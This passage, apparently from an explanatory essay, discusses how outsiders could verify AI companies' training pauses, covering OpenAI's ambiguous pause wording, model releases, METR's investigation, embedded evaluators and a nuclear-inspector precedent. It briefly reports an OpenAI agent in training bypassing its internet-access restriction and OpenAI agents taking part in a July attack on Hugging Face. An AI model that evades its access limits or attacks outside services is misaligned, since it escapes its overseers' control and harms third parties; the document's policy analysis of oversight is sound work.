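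OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. If "with tool-use" applied only to inference (running a model after training), OpenAI had promised to stop all training of those models. If it applied to the whole list, training in which the model used no tools could continue. OpenAI said it defined tool use broadly, which reduces the difference, but an agreement between governments would need clearer wording.

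Neither company claimed to have stopped everything, and in their announcements neither committed to stop buying chips, building data centres or hiring researchers. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after describing its pause. A company that pauses one kind of training has made no promise about the rest, so this is not evidence of deception. But a foreign analyst who heard only that American companies had "paused AI" would have greatly overestimated what had changed.

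Outsiders could confirm some of the consequences, such as which models the companies released and when. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that OpenAI had abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. That decision probably cost the company revenue, so it was better evidence of caution than a statement alone. But outsiders could not see which training runs had stopped. Satellite images and electricity records would not have settled this either, because a company can use the same chips to serve customers while it pauses training.

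A company can let outsiders see more. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved and worked together during the July attack on Hugging Face. The attack was already over when METR investigated. To verify a pause, investigators would need continued access so they could keep checking until it ended.

Embedded evaluators could help check whether a company has paused the training runs it says it has. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to admit them, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). An evaluator could compare the list of paused runs with records of chip use, read changes to the training code, and ask engineers about their current work. The evaluator would have a good chance of noticing if chips were still training a model the company said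 it had paused.

Scher offers a precedent from nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and the power companies cannot dismiss them. An AI evaluator whose access depended on the company's goodwill might hesitate to report a problem, and the company could limit what the evaluator published. The pledges would be more convincing if they protected evaluators' access and their freedom to publish.

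Evaluators would still see only the companies that admitted them. A Chinese official who trusted their reports could learn that OpenAI had stopped a particular training run, but not whether the US government had a secret project elsewhere. The official might not trust the reports if every evaluator was American. China could ask to send its own experts, but OpenAI would have to let a rival's engineers examine some of its most valuable secrets, and the US government would probably object even if OpenAI agreed.
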